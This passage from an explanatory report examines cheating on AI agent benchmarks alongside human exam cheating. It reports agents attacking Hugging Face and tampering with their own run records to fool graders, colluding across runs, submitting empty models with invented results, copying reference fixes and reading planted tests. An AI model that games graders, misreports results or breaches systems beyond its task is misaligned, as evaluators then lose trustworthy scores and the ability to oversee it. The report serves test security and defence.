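OpenAI's report and the outside investigation differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Fortune (2026) had similarly reported in July that the agents were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the grader worked.

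Their strongest evidence is that, within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks. The agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they believed that the grader would examine their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Knowing how the grader worked might help them avoid failing, but another copy of the flag would not. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own runs to fool the grader.

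OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not have the check that the agents feared. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, the agents could have achieved a perfect score just by submitting the flags they had. Their belief in the check made them reluctant to submit those flags, which may have protected the score to some extent, but it also gave them a reason to attack Hugging Face.

The investigators had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour of recruitment. The model classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other runs. The main motive was the grader for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect these classifications closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate because a record of another agent's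 run could reveal both a solution and details of the grader.

The two accounts overlap, and OpenAI's report also describes attempts to trick the grader. But the investigators' account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce any flag kept looking. The difference matters for test security. Keeping solutions off Hugging Face would have removed much of the incentive for agents that mainly wanted solutions, but it would have done little to discourage agents that wanted to understand the grader. Telling the agents the truth about the grader might have protected Hugging Face, but they could then have submitted their flags and made the score worthless.

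### How far outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for analysing the data. OpenAI gave them a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that had led the attack.

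The investigators checked how complete their data were by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking in their transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They estimated that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board, which is good coverage for the days of the attack. However, OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The events in May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were out of scope, so the evidence for them comes mainly from OpenAI.

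OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some figures. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their editing decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators.

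Another weakness is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, even though it was one of the two models involved in the incident, because there was far too much for them to read themselves. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They found no case of it lying but could not rule that out.

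OpenAI's report also omits the exact prompt, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt's main restriction, but readers cannot check the wording. This matters because several earlier cases of apparent cheating turned out to depend on what the prompt said.

### Runs that are not independent

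Collusion can raise a score and can also make it look more precise than it is. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 100 times and it passes 50 times. If the runs are independent, the standard error is five percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 60%.

Now suppose the agents shared information in groups of 10, so that the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect, a term from survey statistics, is the factor by which this grouping increases the variance of the result. For groups of size m with correlation ρ, it is

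1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

Dividing 100 by 5.5 gives about 18, so the 100 runs provide only as much information as about 18 independent ones. The confidence interval widens to about 27%–73%. An evaluator who doesn't know about the groups would still report 40%–60%, and might announce a difference between two models that was only noise.

Even without collusion, runs on the same task tend to pass or fail together because the task is easy or hard. Evaluators can allow for this because they know which runs had which task, but they don't know which runs colluded. Colluding groups may also cut across tasks, as they did on OpenAI's message board, where hundreds of agents with different tasks worked on the same ways to cheat.

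Large groups of colluding runs reduce the effective sample size the most. If 1,200 runs share one message board and their results have a correlation ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is about 121, so the runs provide about as much information as 10 independent ones. Adding more runs to the same board hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 here.

By the same formula, averaging three models' forecasts is equivalent to averaging about 1.2 independent forecasts, given the error correlation of 0.77 found in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. For three people's forecasts, with a correlation of 0.2, the equivalent is about 2.1. An evaluator who asks three similar models whether an agent cheated may likewise gain little from the second and third if the models' errors are as closely correlated.

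A wider confidence interval doesn't correct the score. On ExploitGym, an agent able to solve every task that any OpenAI model had solved would pass 700 of 898, or 78%. With flags from the message board, it could pass all 898. The effect on the actual scores is unclear because Wijk and colleagues did not establish what most agents finally submitted. This was partly because a large share of the runs ended suddenly early on 12 July.

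Collusion would also distort a comparison between the two models. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol could read what agents running the research model had discovered, so if one model was better at these tasks, the scores might understate its lead.

With nearly complete records, an evaluator could identify the runs that never accessed the board, but counting only those runs would make the model look better than it is. Agents were more likely to join the board if their tasks were hard and they had been working for a long time, so too many of the remaining runs would be on easy tasks. The evaluator could correct for this by calculating the pass rate separately for each task, but only for tasks with enough runs left.

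## Tampering with tests and marking

Teachers, as well as candidates, sometimes cheat in exams. When officials judge schools by their test results, teachers gain from high scores, and they often handle the answer sheets. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for cheating by teachers in Chicago, where elementary pupils took a multiple-choice test of reading and maths every year. Before sending off the sheets, staff "cleaned" them by erasing stray marks and darkening faint answers, which also gave them a chance to correct wrong answers.

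### Teachers who changed answers

The Chicago study combined two indicators. One was an implausible rise and fall in scores. Altering answers raises a class's results but teaches the pupils nothing, so the same pupils should make unusually little progress the next year. Let g₁ be the class's rank for progress this year, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and g₂ the same pupils' rank next year. The indicator is

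g₁² + (1 − g₂)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)² = 1.71, while a class that ranks in the middle both times scores 0.5.

The other indicator was suspicious answer patterns. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class on how unlikely it was that its most surprising block of identical answers arose by chance, how closely its pupils' answers matched overall, how much that match varied between questions, and how often pupils got hard questions right but easy ones wrong.

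Either pattern can occur without cheating. A gifted teacher can produce large gains, and pupils who have studied the same material can give similar answers. The two indicators were only weakly related across most classes. Among the classes with the most suspicious answers, however, large swings in scores were far more common than the trend in the other classes predicted. Jacob and Levitt attributed the excess to cheating and estimated that cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classes a year.

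When the researchers simulated cheating by altering six answers for half of a class, the method detected it less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged a simulated good teacher who achieved similar gains as a cheat only 2% of the time.

The best evidence of cheating came in 2002, when Chicago let Jacob and Levitt retest more than 100 classes under controlled conditions, a few weeks after the normal exam. The classes most likely to have cheated had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, and they lost 16.2 of those points on the retest. Classes with large gains but ordinary answer patterns gained another half point on the retest.

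Teachers who tested their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Only third-grade teachers tested their own pupils, so the difference may partly reflect something else about that grade. Classes that combined two grades, and therefore needed two sets of correct answers, were 65% less likely to show signs of cheating.

### The erasures in Atlanta

Jacob and Levitt had no access to answer sheets, but the state of Georgia did when it audited a 2008 maths retest. The *Comprehensive Audit Report* (2009) by the Governor's Office of Student Achievement (GOSA) compared the number of answers changed from wrong to right. The comparison group averaged 0.75 such changes, while five suspect schools averaged between 1.77 and 15.19.

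The state then examined every elementary and middle school's answer sheets from the spring 2009 exam. A scanner counted the answers changed from wrong to right, and the testing company flagged any class more than three standard deviations above the state average for its grade and subject. In Atlanta, 52 of 90 schools had more than a fifth of their classes flagged, compared with 54 of about 1,800 schools elsewhere in Georgia. These figures come from the Governor's Special Investigators' *Georgia investigation into cheating in Atlanta Public Schools*, completed in June 2011.

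An erasure count can show that pupils probably did not make the changes, but it can't show who did. The investigators held more than 2,100 interviews and implicated 178 educators at 44 of the 56 schools they examined. Of the 178, 82 confessed and 38 were principals. At Parks Middle School, the principal organised teachers to change answers and took the testing coordinator, who would not have allowed it, out for a "retirement lunch". The erasure limit flagged 89.5% of the school's classes in 2009 but 4% in 2010, after press coverage and visits by state representatives to some of the district's schools.

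People who gain from a score should not control the marking. In Atlanta, teachers corrected students' answer sheets, principals supervised the teachers, and the district investigated complaints about itself. According to the State of Georgia's *Atlanta Public Schools Sets New Security Procedures to Improve CRCT Integrity*, the district later introduced security monitoring in each building, "led by school principals". Given what the investigators had found, outsiders would have been a better choice to lead it.

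### Agent, developer and benchmark author

A bad mark in an agent test can be the fault of the agent, the developer who entered it or the benchmark's author.

The agent is at fault when it games the grader, as o4-mini did in CAISI's tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train a prediction model and report how well it worked. The agent read the program that would check its submission, saw that it did not test the model, and handed in an empty model file with invented results. In its written reasoning, the agent described this as prioritising a valid submission when time was short.

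The developer is at fault when its harness supplies the answer. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2026) used a tool called Meerkat to search large collections of transcripts and found more than 1,000 runs affected in this way, including those behind the top three entries on Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. They also confirmed 28 cases, across six benchmarks, in which agents had cheated. Developers spoiled far more runs than agents did, but this doesn't mean that more developers than agents cheated, because one harness with an answer in it can spoil every run a developer submits.

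The benchmark's author is at fault when the grader accepts wrong work. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, which tests agents on websites. An agent asked how long a journey would take mistakenly answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the grader marked this correct, although the right answer was 63 minutes.

More than one party can be to blame for an inflated score. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, which scored 81.4% on SWE-bench but got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying official fixes from the software's version history. The agent copied the answers, the test environment contained them, and the developer published the score. Improving the agent's behaviour would still have left the answers in the environment, and sealing the environment would not stop another developer from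 putting answers in its harness.

### Audits of benchmarks

Wang and colleagues also built BenchJack, an AI tool that audits benchmarks before anyone relies on their scores. BenchJack studies how a benchmark marks its tasks, looks for known types of flaw, and then tries to earn the highest possible score without solving anything. It may use only information and actions that an agent would have during a normal run. In ten popular benchmarks, it found 219 flaws of eight types:

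| Flaw | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent shares an environment with the grader and can affect its own mark |
| Answers within reach | The agent can obtain the reference solution |
| Running untrusted code | The grader executes material that the agent controls |
| Persuadable judge | A submission can sway a language model that acts as the grader |
| Weak text matching | The right keywords earn a pass without a correct answer |
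| Gaps in the scoring logic | The grader checks something easier than the task |
| Trusting the agent's output | The grader believes results that the agent could have influenced |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers or network access that it doesn't need |

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Many of the 219 flaws affected only one task, but a single flaw in shared marking software could expose a whole benchmark.

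Wang and colleagues then had a coding agent patch the flaws and ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original attacks, but BenchJack usually found new ones. The share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. On those four, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share from nearly 100% to under 10%. It reached zero on WebArena and on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. BenchJack found no more attacks on those two, but a stronger attacker might. On several other benchmarks, the agent and the grader shared an environment, and no patch could compensate for that.

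In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks. They told three leading models to look for shortcuts but did not show them the grader's code. The models passed 323 tasks (16%) without doing the work. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the models found three unrelated ways to pass without setting one up.

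The count of hackable tasks depends on the version of the audit. In April, *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) listed 331. In October, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found 409 out of 1,860, or 22%. All three counts are based on 3,632 successful attacks.

The number of hackable tasks depends even more on the attacker. In Zhong and colleagues' audit, only 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were hackable, whereas BenchJack could pass nearly all of Terminal-Bench. BenchJack had analyzed the benchmark's code and could exploit weaknesses common to every task, while the models in Zhong and colleagues' audit were given only the task they were attempting.

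In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to fool the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, changing only the model used for the attack. In 22.4% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official fix. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8% of cases. The tasks came from the start of the benchmark and involved only two software projects, so neither figure is a good estimate for the whole benchmark. But the comparison shows that an audit can go out of date even if nobody changes the tests.

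### Exploitable and exploited

The attackers in these audits were instructed to cheat, so their success shows only what an agent could do to a benchmark. One demonstration is enough to prove that a flaw exists. To find out whether the flaw inflated a published score, an auditor has to examine the submissions behind that score, and usually needs the transcript to tell whether an agent exploited the flaw.

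The share of tasks that can be hacked may be very different from the share of passing submissions that are wrong. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Rajan's attacker could hack 9 of 112 tasks (8%), but a model that reviewed 1,344 passing submissions judged 12 (0.9%) to be wrong. Those 12 do not prove gaming, because an agent can misunderstand a bug and submit an honest but faulty repair that the tests accept. Other benchmarks may have many more wrong passes. Rajan describes TestJack, which wrote extra tests for 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks and rejected 34.4% of the runs.

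Comparing pass rates is a poor way to detect cheating. Across 134 public SWE-bench submissions, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Rajan found that most of this gap arose because the hackable tasks were possible for models to pass, whereas some of the others were nearly impossible.

An exploitable grader can also do harm before an evaluation, because developers use similar graders to choose training examples. Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and been used to train an open-source coding agent. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be incorrect fixes, including one that checked for the test's inputs and returned stored answers. Training on these patches rewarded incorrect work, though nobody has shown what effect this had.

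### Measuring what agents do

Researchers measure how often agents take shortcuts unprompted by giving them ordinary tasks and leaving shortcuts available. Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark includes tasks such as searching server logs and speeding up slow programs. The prompt doesn't mention cheating or monitoring. A grader outside the sandbox recalculates the correct answer. Separate rules search the logs for exploits such as reading the grader's files, skipping required steps or changing the marking code, so a run with the correct answer can still be flagged.

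Across 13 models, the exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. These models are now old, but two comparisons are still useful. DeepSeek-V3 has the same underlying model as R1-Zero but had much less reinforcement learning (training by reward), and its exploit rate was 0.6%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Thaman also made the honest work harder while leaving the shortcuts unchanged, and every model's exploit rate rose. Sonnet 4.5 went from 0% to 1.8%, a change too small to mean much by itself.

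Deciding from a log whether an agent cheated can be difficult. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid most of this difficulty by planting the shortcuts themselves. They added a file system to text-based games and hid shortcuts in it, such as the solution or the opponent's instructions. Software records when an agent uses one. On average, 12 models took a planted shortcut in 17.2% of trials of three games each. In longer trials of a word game, agents that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

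Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, applied the same idea to 89 command-line tasks. They put the reference solution and the hidden tests in a folder that the agent could open, as if someone had left them there by accident. Without any warning in the task prompt, the share of runs in which the agent used the folder was:

| Model | Runs |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% |
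| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% |

These figures could miss some cheating, because the software detects only shortcuts that the researchers planted. They may also overstate it, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not tell agents to keep out. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. That might not count as cheating, but the run is still poor evidence that the model could have done the task unaided.

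A model's cheating rate on one such benchmark is also a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues gave four of the five models a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of its tasks. On a third benchmark, EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the planted-folder test but least often on the benchmark with contradictory tests. To find out whether an agent will interfere with a particular grader, evaluators should test it on a similar one.

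### Protecting the marking

The simplest protection is to keep the answer key, the hidden tests and the grader's files where the agent can't reach them. Thaman combined this with stricter checks on submissions and randomised intermediate results. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after), which suggests that honest agents didn't need the access they lost.

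Agents often need to see some tests while they work, so the evaluator should restore the original files before marking. SWE-bench restores the test files it knows about, but Wang and colleagues found that it leaves in place other files an agent has added. They found that this gap was enough to pass almost every task without repairing anything. It is safer to start from a clean copy and accept only the changes the task calls for, though this takes some judgement because a genuine repair may also need a new file.

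Marking in a separate environment is easy when the answer is a number or text. When the answer is software, the grader has to run the agent's code to test it, and the code can interfere with the result while it runs. The evaluator can run the code in one environment and judge its output in another, treating everything the code reports as untrusted.

The last protection is to attack the benchmark before releasing it. Programming contests already do this. The LessWrong post *every benchmark is broken* describes how testers write deliberately flawed solutions to find gaps in a contest's tests. On the contest site Codeforces, the public can also submit inputs that break an apparently correct solution, and the site adds every successful input to the tests.

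Zhong and colleagues automated the repair of graders with three AI agents. A "hacker" looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a "fixer" changes the grader to block it, and a "solver" checks that honest work still passes. They tested the repaired graders with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model than the one that had made the repairs. On KernelBench, which tests the writing of fast code for graphics chips, its success rate at cheating fell from 76% to 0%. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, it fell only from 39% to 17%. KernelBench tasks share one grader, so a single repair protects them all, but many Terminal-Bench weaknesses are specific to one task.

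Rajan reports a larger improvement from combining this process with a separate environment for the grader, which cut Claude Opus 5's rate of successful attacks on Terminal-Bench from 69.9% to 12.1%. That is good progress, but enough attacks still succeed that evaluators can't skip checking the runs.

Tests added to block cheating can also reject correct answers, which lowers honest agents' scores. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of the tests also rejected the official fix. Many existing tests have the same fault. An OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Running every new test against a known correct answer catches the worst cases, but a test may still reject a correct answer that takes a different approach.

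Manual repair doesn't guarantee security either. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks from the new version and could still hack 23.

None of these measures stops a developer from putting answers in its own harness, because the developer controls what the agent receives before the grader sees anything. Chicago's schools guarded against the equivalent problem cheaply by having teachers above third grade swap classes for the exam. A benchmark's maintainers could run the agents themselves or, if that costs too much, require developers to submit their harnesses and transcripts, then rerun a random sample of tasks. A developer whose score depended on hidden answers would probably do much worse on the rerun, as Chicago's suspect classes did.

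## Rules, warnings and the pressure to cheat

Locking away the answers and the marking removes chances to cheat. Examiners also try to discourage candidates from taking the chances that remain, by asking them to promise honesty or telling them what happens to cheats. Evaluators can try the same with agents by adding only a few lines to the prompt.

A common account of why people cheat comes from the study of fraud. In 1953 the criminologist Donald Cressey, who had interviewed imprisoned embezzlers, described a combination of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation that later writers called the fraud triangle. A student who is about to fail a course is under pressure, has an opportunity if left unsupervised with a phone, and can rationalise cheating by believing that everyone else does it. Honour codes are meant to make cheating harder to rationalise, while warnings make the opportunity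 look riskier.

The fraud triangle fits agents fairly well, as long as it isn't taken as a claim about their psychology. The pressure is an instruction to succeed at something the agent can't do, and the opportunity is an open connection or a readable answer file. The excuse may be a vague or false prompt, such as those described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which said Claude had no internet access when it did.

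### Promises and warnings in online exams

Corrigan-Gibbs, Gupta and colleagues (2015), in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments*, tested an honour code and a warning on students taking the final exam of a free online algorithms course in India. Students had a reason to cheat, because the top scorers got an interview for an internship at Microsoft Research India, which ran the course. Some students, chosen at random, saw no extra message. Others had to type out either an honour code promising not to visit other websites or a warning about the consequences of getting caught, such as suspension of their course account.

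The researchers compared answers to the one written question with each other and with the web. They also posted the exam questions on a public website as a trap. Each question had a button to show the answer, but clicking it only produced a fake timeout. The site could identify students who visited it from their exam computer but not those who used a phone, so the study's cheating rates are lower bounds.

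In August 2014, 34% of students cheated with no message, 25% with the honour code and 15% with the warning. Only the warning's effect was highly significant, but the difference between the warning and honour code groups was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses. In a second exam in February 2015, with half as many students, 26% cheated with no message and 13% with the warning, a similar fall but not a statistically significant one. The warning also roughly halved cheating in a separate experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

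Cheating did the students little good. Those who cheated averaged 30% on the August exam, compared with 40% for everyone else, and none of the copied written answers was correct. Two students submitted a passage about cowbirds from an ornithology journal, which was the top search result for a phrase in the question, but agents are much better at finding the right page.

Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues use a theory from Mazar and colleagues to explain why warnings might work where honour codes don't. In this theory, people weigh the gains from cheating against the risk of punishment, but they also want to see themselves as honest. A warning changes how they weigh gains against risk, whereas an honour code relies on their self-image, and breaking a promise typed into a website may trouble people less than breaking one signed on paper.

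The evidence for honour codes was also weaker than it looked in 2015. A well-known study by Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed at the top instead of the bottom. The journal retracted it in 2021, after other researchers found strong evidence of fabricated data in one of its experiments. In 2018, a group of laboratories repeated an experiment by Mazar and colleagues in which recalling the Ten Commandments had reduced cheating, and found no such effect.

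Warnings don't always work either. Dench and Joyce, in *Information and Credible Sanctions in Curbing Online Cheating Among Undergraduates*, told some students that their university could detect plagiarism, which made little difference. Telling students who had cheated that they had been caught and were on a watch list reduced later attempts by at least 65%. The second warning is hard to use on an agent, which normally starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. The evaluator would have to catch the agent cheating and tell it so during the same run.

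### Twenty-two models and three prompts

The closest equivalent for agents is *Every Model Cheats* (2026), by Kouremetis, Ads Dawson (a security researcher, not Phillip Dawson) and colleagues. They gave 22 models from seven companies the 23 medium-difficulty tasks in Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles with published solutions. Every agent had a web search tool and up to 30 minutes per task.

Each model attempted each task once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The first prompt did not mention cheating. The second added a plain rule telling the agent to solve the challenge legitimately and not to look for the flag in configuration files or for a solution online. The third, severe prompt stated that the evaluation was monitored, listed four kinds of forbidden act and threatened automatic failure, even for a correct flag. The researchers audited all the runs but left 23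 out of the analysis because Grok 4.20 mostly gave up immediately under the plain rule.

| | No instruction | Plain rule | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the agent tried to cheat | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate (passes with no sign of cheating) | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The solve rate rose when the prompt forbade cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that agents that would have cheated early put their effort into the task instead, and that some of them succeeded. But part of the rise may come from how they count cheating. They count any run in which the agent searches for a write-up as cheating, even if it finds nothing useful. If an agent searches in vain and then breaks into the server by itself, its run counts as cheating, but the same agent would count as an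 honest solver if a rule in the prompt stopped it from searching.

On either explanation, the models often copied when they could have done the work themselves. Without any instruction, they had 132 clean passes and 78 that involved cheating. Under the severe prompt, clean passes rose by 42, just over half of the 78. This is only a net figure, but it suggests that discarding every cheated pass would underestimate what these models could do.

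The threat produced no more honest solves than the plain rule, with 174 under each. It may have led some models to solve fewer tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks under the plain rule and 14 under the severe prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of a model over the 23 tasks can differ by about four tasks by chance, so a gap of six is suggestive, but one such gap among 22 models is not surprising.

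Models responded very differently. With nothing forbidding it, Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of tasks, more than any other model, but it did not try at all under the severe prompt. Grok 4.20 fell only from 52% to 43%. Gemini 3 Flash appeared to get worse under the plain rule, going from 7 tasks to 16, but its sessions were unusually long in that condition. It fell to zero under the severe prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one more cheated pass under the plain rule than with no instruction, and Qwen3 Coder Next had two more under the severe prompt. Kouremetis and colleagues treat all these increases as noise, which is reasonable with one run per task.

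The kind of cheating also changed. With no instruction, agents searched the web for answers on 161 tasks and looked for them inside their own sandboxes on 15. Under the severe prompt, the figures were 25 and 20. Most of the change in proportions came from agents giving up web searches, but seven models that had never looked for answers inside the sandbox began to do so under the severe prompt. Both rules mentioned places in the sandbox where a flag might be, which may have given some agents the idea.

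In seven runs under the severe prompt and one under the plain rule, an agent mentioned the rule in its written reasoning and then broke it.

### How the audit worked, and why the figure is so high

The audit had four stages. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript and labelled any cheating. A program then searched the same transcripts for suspicious patterns, such as a web search containing the name of the competition a puzzle came from. The researchers set the program to flag too much rather than too little. The model then rechecked, in context, anything only the program had flagged. A person settled the remaining disagreements and spot-checked the model's less confident verdicts.

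The program was necessary because the judge, Sonnet 4.6, tended to miss signs of cheating in transcripts of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. Kouremetis and colleagues didn't measure the judge's accuracy on Cybench before they began, but relied on earlier work on a similar task. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 22 models tested, and its own rate of attempted cheating was the second lowest. The pattern search and the human checks limit any bias, but a judge that wasn't among the tested models would have been better.

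Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating. CAISI found 0.3%, and Stein, Brown and colleagues found 3.4% with their Meerkat tool. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, while the Meerkat figure and the new one are shares of successful runs. As a share of all runs without an anti-cheating instruction, the new figure is 78 out of 506, or 15%, which is still about 50 times CAISI's.

Differences in what counted as cheating explain some of the gap. Stein and colleagues required evidence that the agent had found a solution or tampered with the tests, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues counted any search that named the challenge or the competition, as well as searches of the sandbox. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' prompts may already have suppressed some cheating, but that can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI's Cybench prompt hadn't forbidden walkthroughs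 either. The models were also newer.

All four authors work for Dreadnode, an American security company, and they built the harness with its software kit. Such a company stands to gain if people distrust unaudited scores. But the paper reports results for each model and quotes its prompts in full, so another group could repeat the experiment fairly easily. Several runs per task would be the most useful addition.

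### Tasks that cannot be done

In the Cybench study, the pressure to cheat varied with how hard each task was for each model. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made the pressure as high as possible by using tasks that could not be solved honestly.

The researchers started with two existing coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. They had a language model alter the automatic tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the agent must write a function that counts certain whole numbers within a range. For one range the right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In other tasks, two tests require different results for the same input. The prompt says that the written instructions take priority. An honest agent must therefore fail, and any pass means the agent changed the tests or wrote code to fool them.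 For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also checked that neither the official fix nor an empty submission passed.

The design has a great advantage over transcript audits. Its pass rate is the cheating rate, so nobody has to judge whether a particular act was cheating.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests had one wrong expected value, and on 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. It cheated on only 2.9% of the short LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong expected value. GPT-5 dates from 2025, but Roth and colleagues found that newer models also cheat on similar tasks.

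Letting agents resubmit after a failure raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, and raised honest performance on the original tasks from 80% to 83%. A second attempt lets an agent fix a mistake, but it also gives an agent that has found no honest solution another chance to cheat.

Permission to stop reduced cheating by OpenAI's models more than any other remedy except hiding the tests. Zhong and colleagues told agents that if they found an error in the task, they could end the run by submitting a short message asking for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. Performance on the original, solvable tasks dropped only slightly.

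Agents also encounter impossible tasks outside experiments that include them on purpose, as they did on ExploitGym. An evaluator who accidentally sets such tasks and accepts only a pass creates pressure to cheat.

If an agent can stop without penalty, it may stop whenever a task is merely hard. Evaluators can guard against this by including some tasks they know are impossible. They then count a report that a task can't be done as correct if the task is impossible and as a failure if it is solvable. The impossible tasks would also serve as a trap, like the fake answer site in the Indian exam.

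Telling agents not to cheat on impossible tasks has had mixed results. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's cheating rate on impossible coding problems was 37.5% without an instruction not to cheat and 20.0% with one. For the older Opus 4.6, the instruction reduced the rate from 45.0% to 37.5%. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%). That increase may be due to chance, but evaluators shouldn't assume that an instruction that works on one kind of task will work on another.

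### Threat or clarification

Since an agent has no career to lose, the severe prompt in the Cybench study may have only made the task clearer, without deterring anything.

A fair amount of evidence supports that reading. Among the 21 models with results under every prompt, attempts to cheat fell from 155 tasks to 90 under the plain rule, which carried no threat, and then to 33 under the severe prompt, so more than half of the fall came before any threat. ImpossibleBench's prompts never mentioned punishment or monitoring, yet GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% under the loosest wording to 1% under the strictest. The loosest wording told the agent to follow the specification and also to pass all the tests, which was impossible, while the strictest told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. AISI found that models often describe their own cheating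 as allowed, which also suggests that some of it comes from confusion.

Confusion can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that mentioned the rule and then broke it had evidently understood it. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66% to 54%, although the instructions were about as clear as they could be.

A threat could also influence an agent that faces no consequences after the run. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Højmark and colleagues found that training models by rewarding successful results makes them more sensitive to what a grader prefers, at the expense of what the user or developer intended. If such a model is told that copied flags will fail, it has less reason to copy them, because copying would no longer achieve the goal of the run. This resembles deterrence but requires no penalty beyond a failed run.

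An agent that was confused about a rule will follow it once someone explains it, even if nobody checks. An agent that responds to the grader may follow the rule only when it expects a check, or may try to evade the check, as many of the ExploitGym agents did.

The Cybench study can't separate these explanations because its severe prompt changed several things at once. Besides adding the threat, it announced that someone was monitoring the run and gave a longer and more specific list of forbidden acts. Four further comparisons would help:

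1. Give some agents the detailed list with no threat, and others a threat of failure for "cheating" with no list. If clarity is what matters, the list alone should do nearly all the work.
2. Keep the rule the same and vary the stated chance of detection, for instance by saying that an auditor will read 1% or 100% of transcripts. Only an agent that takes account of detection has any reason to respond to the number.
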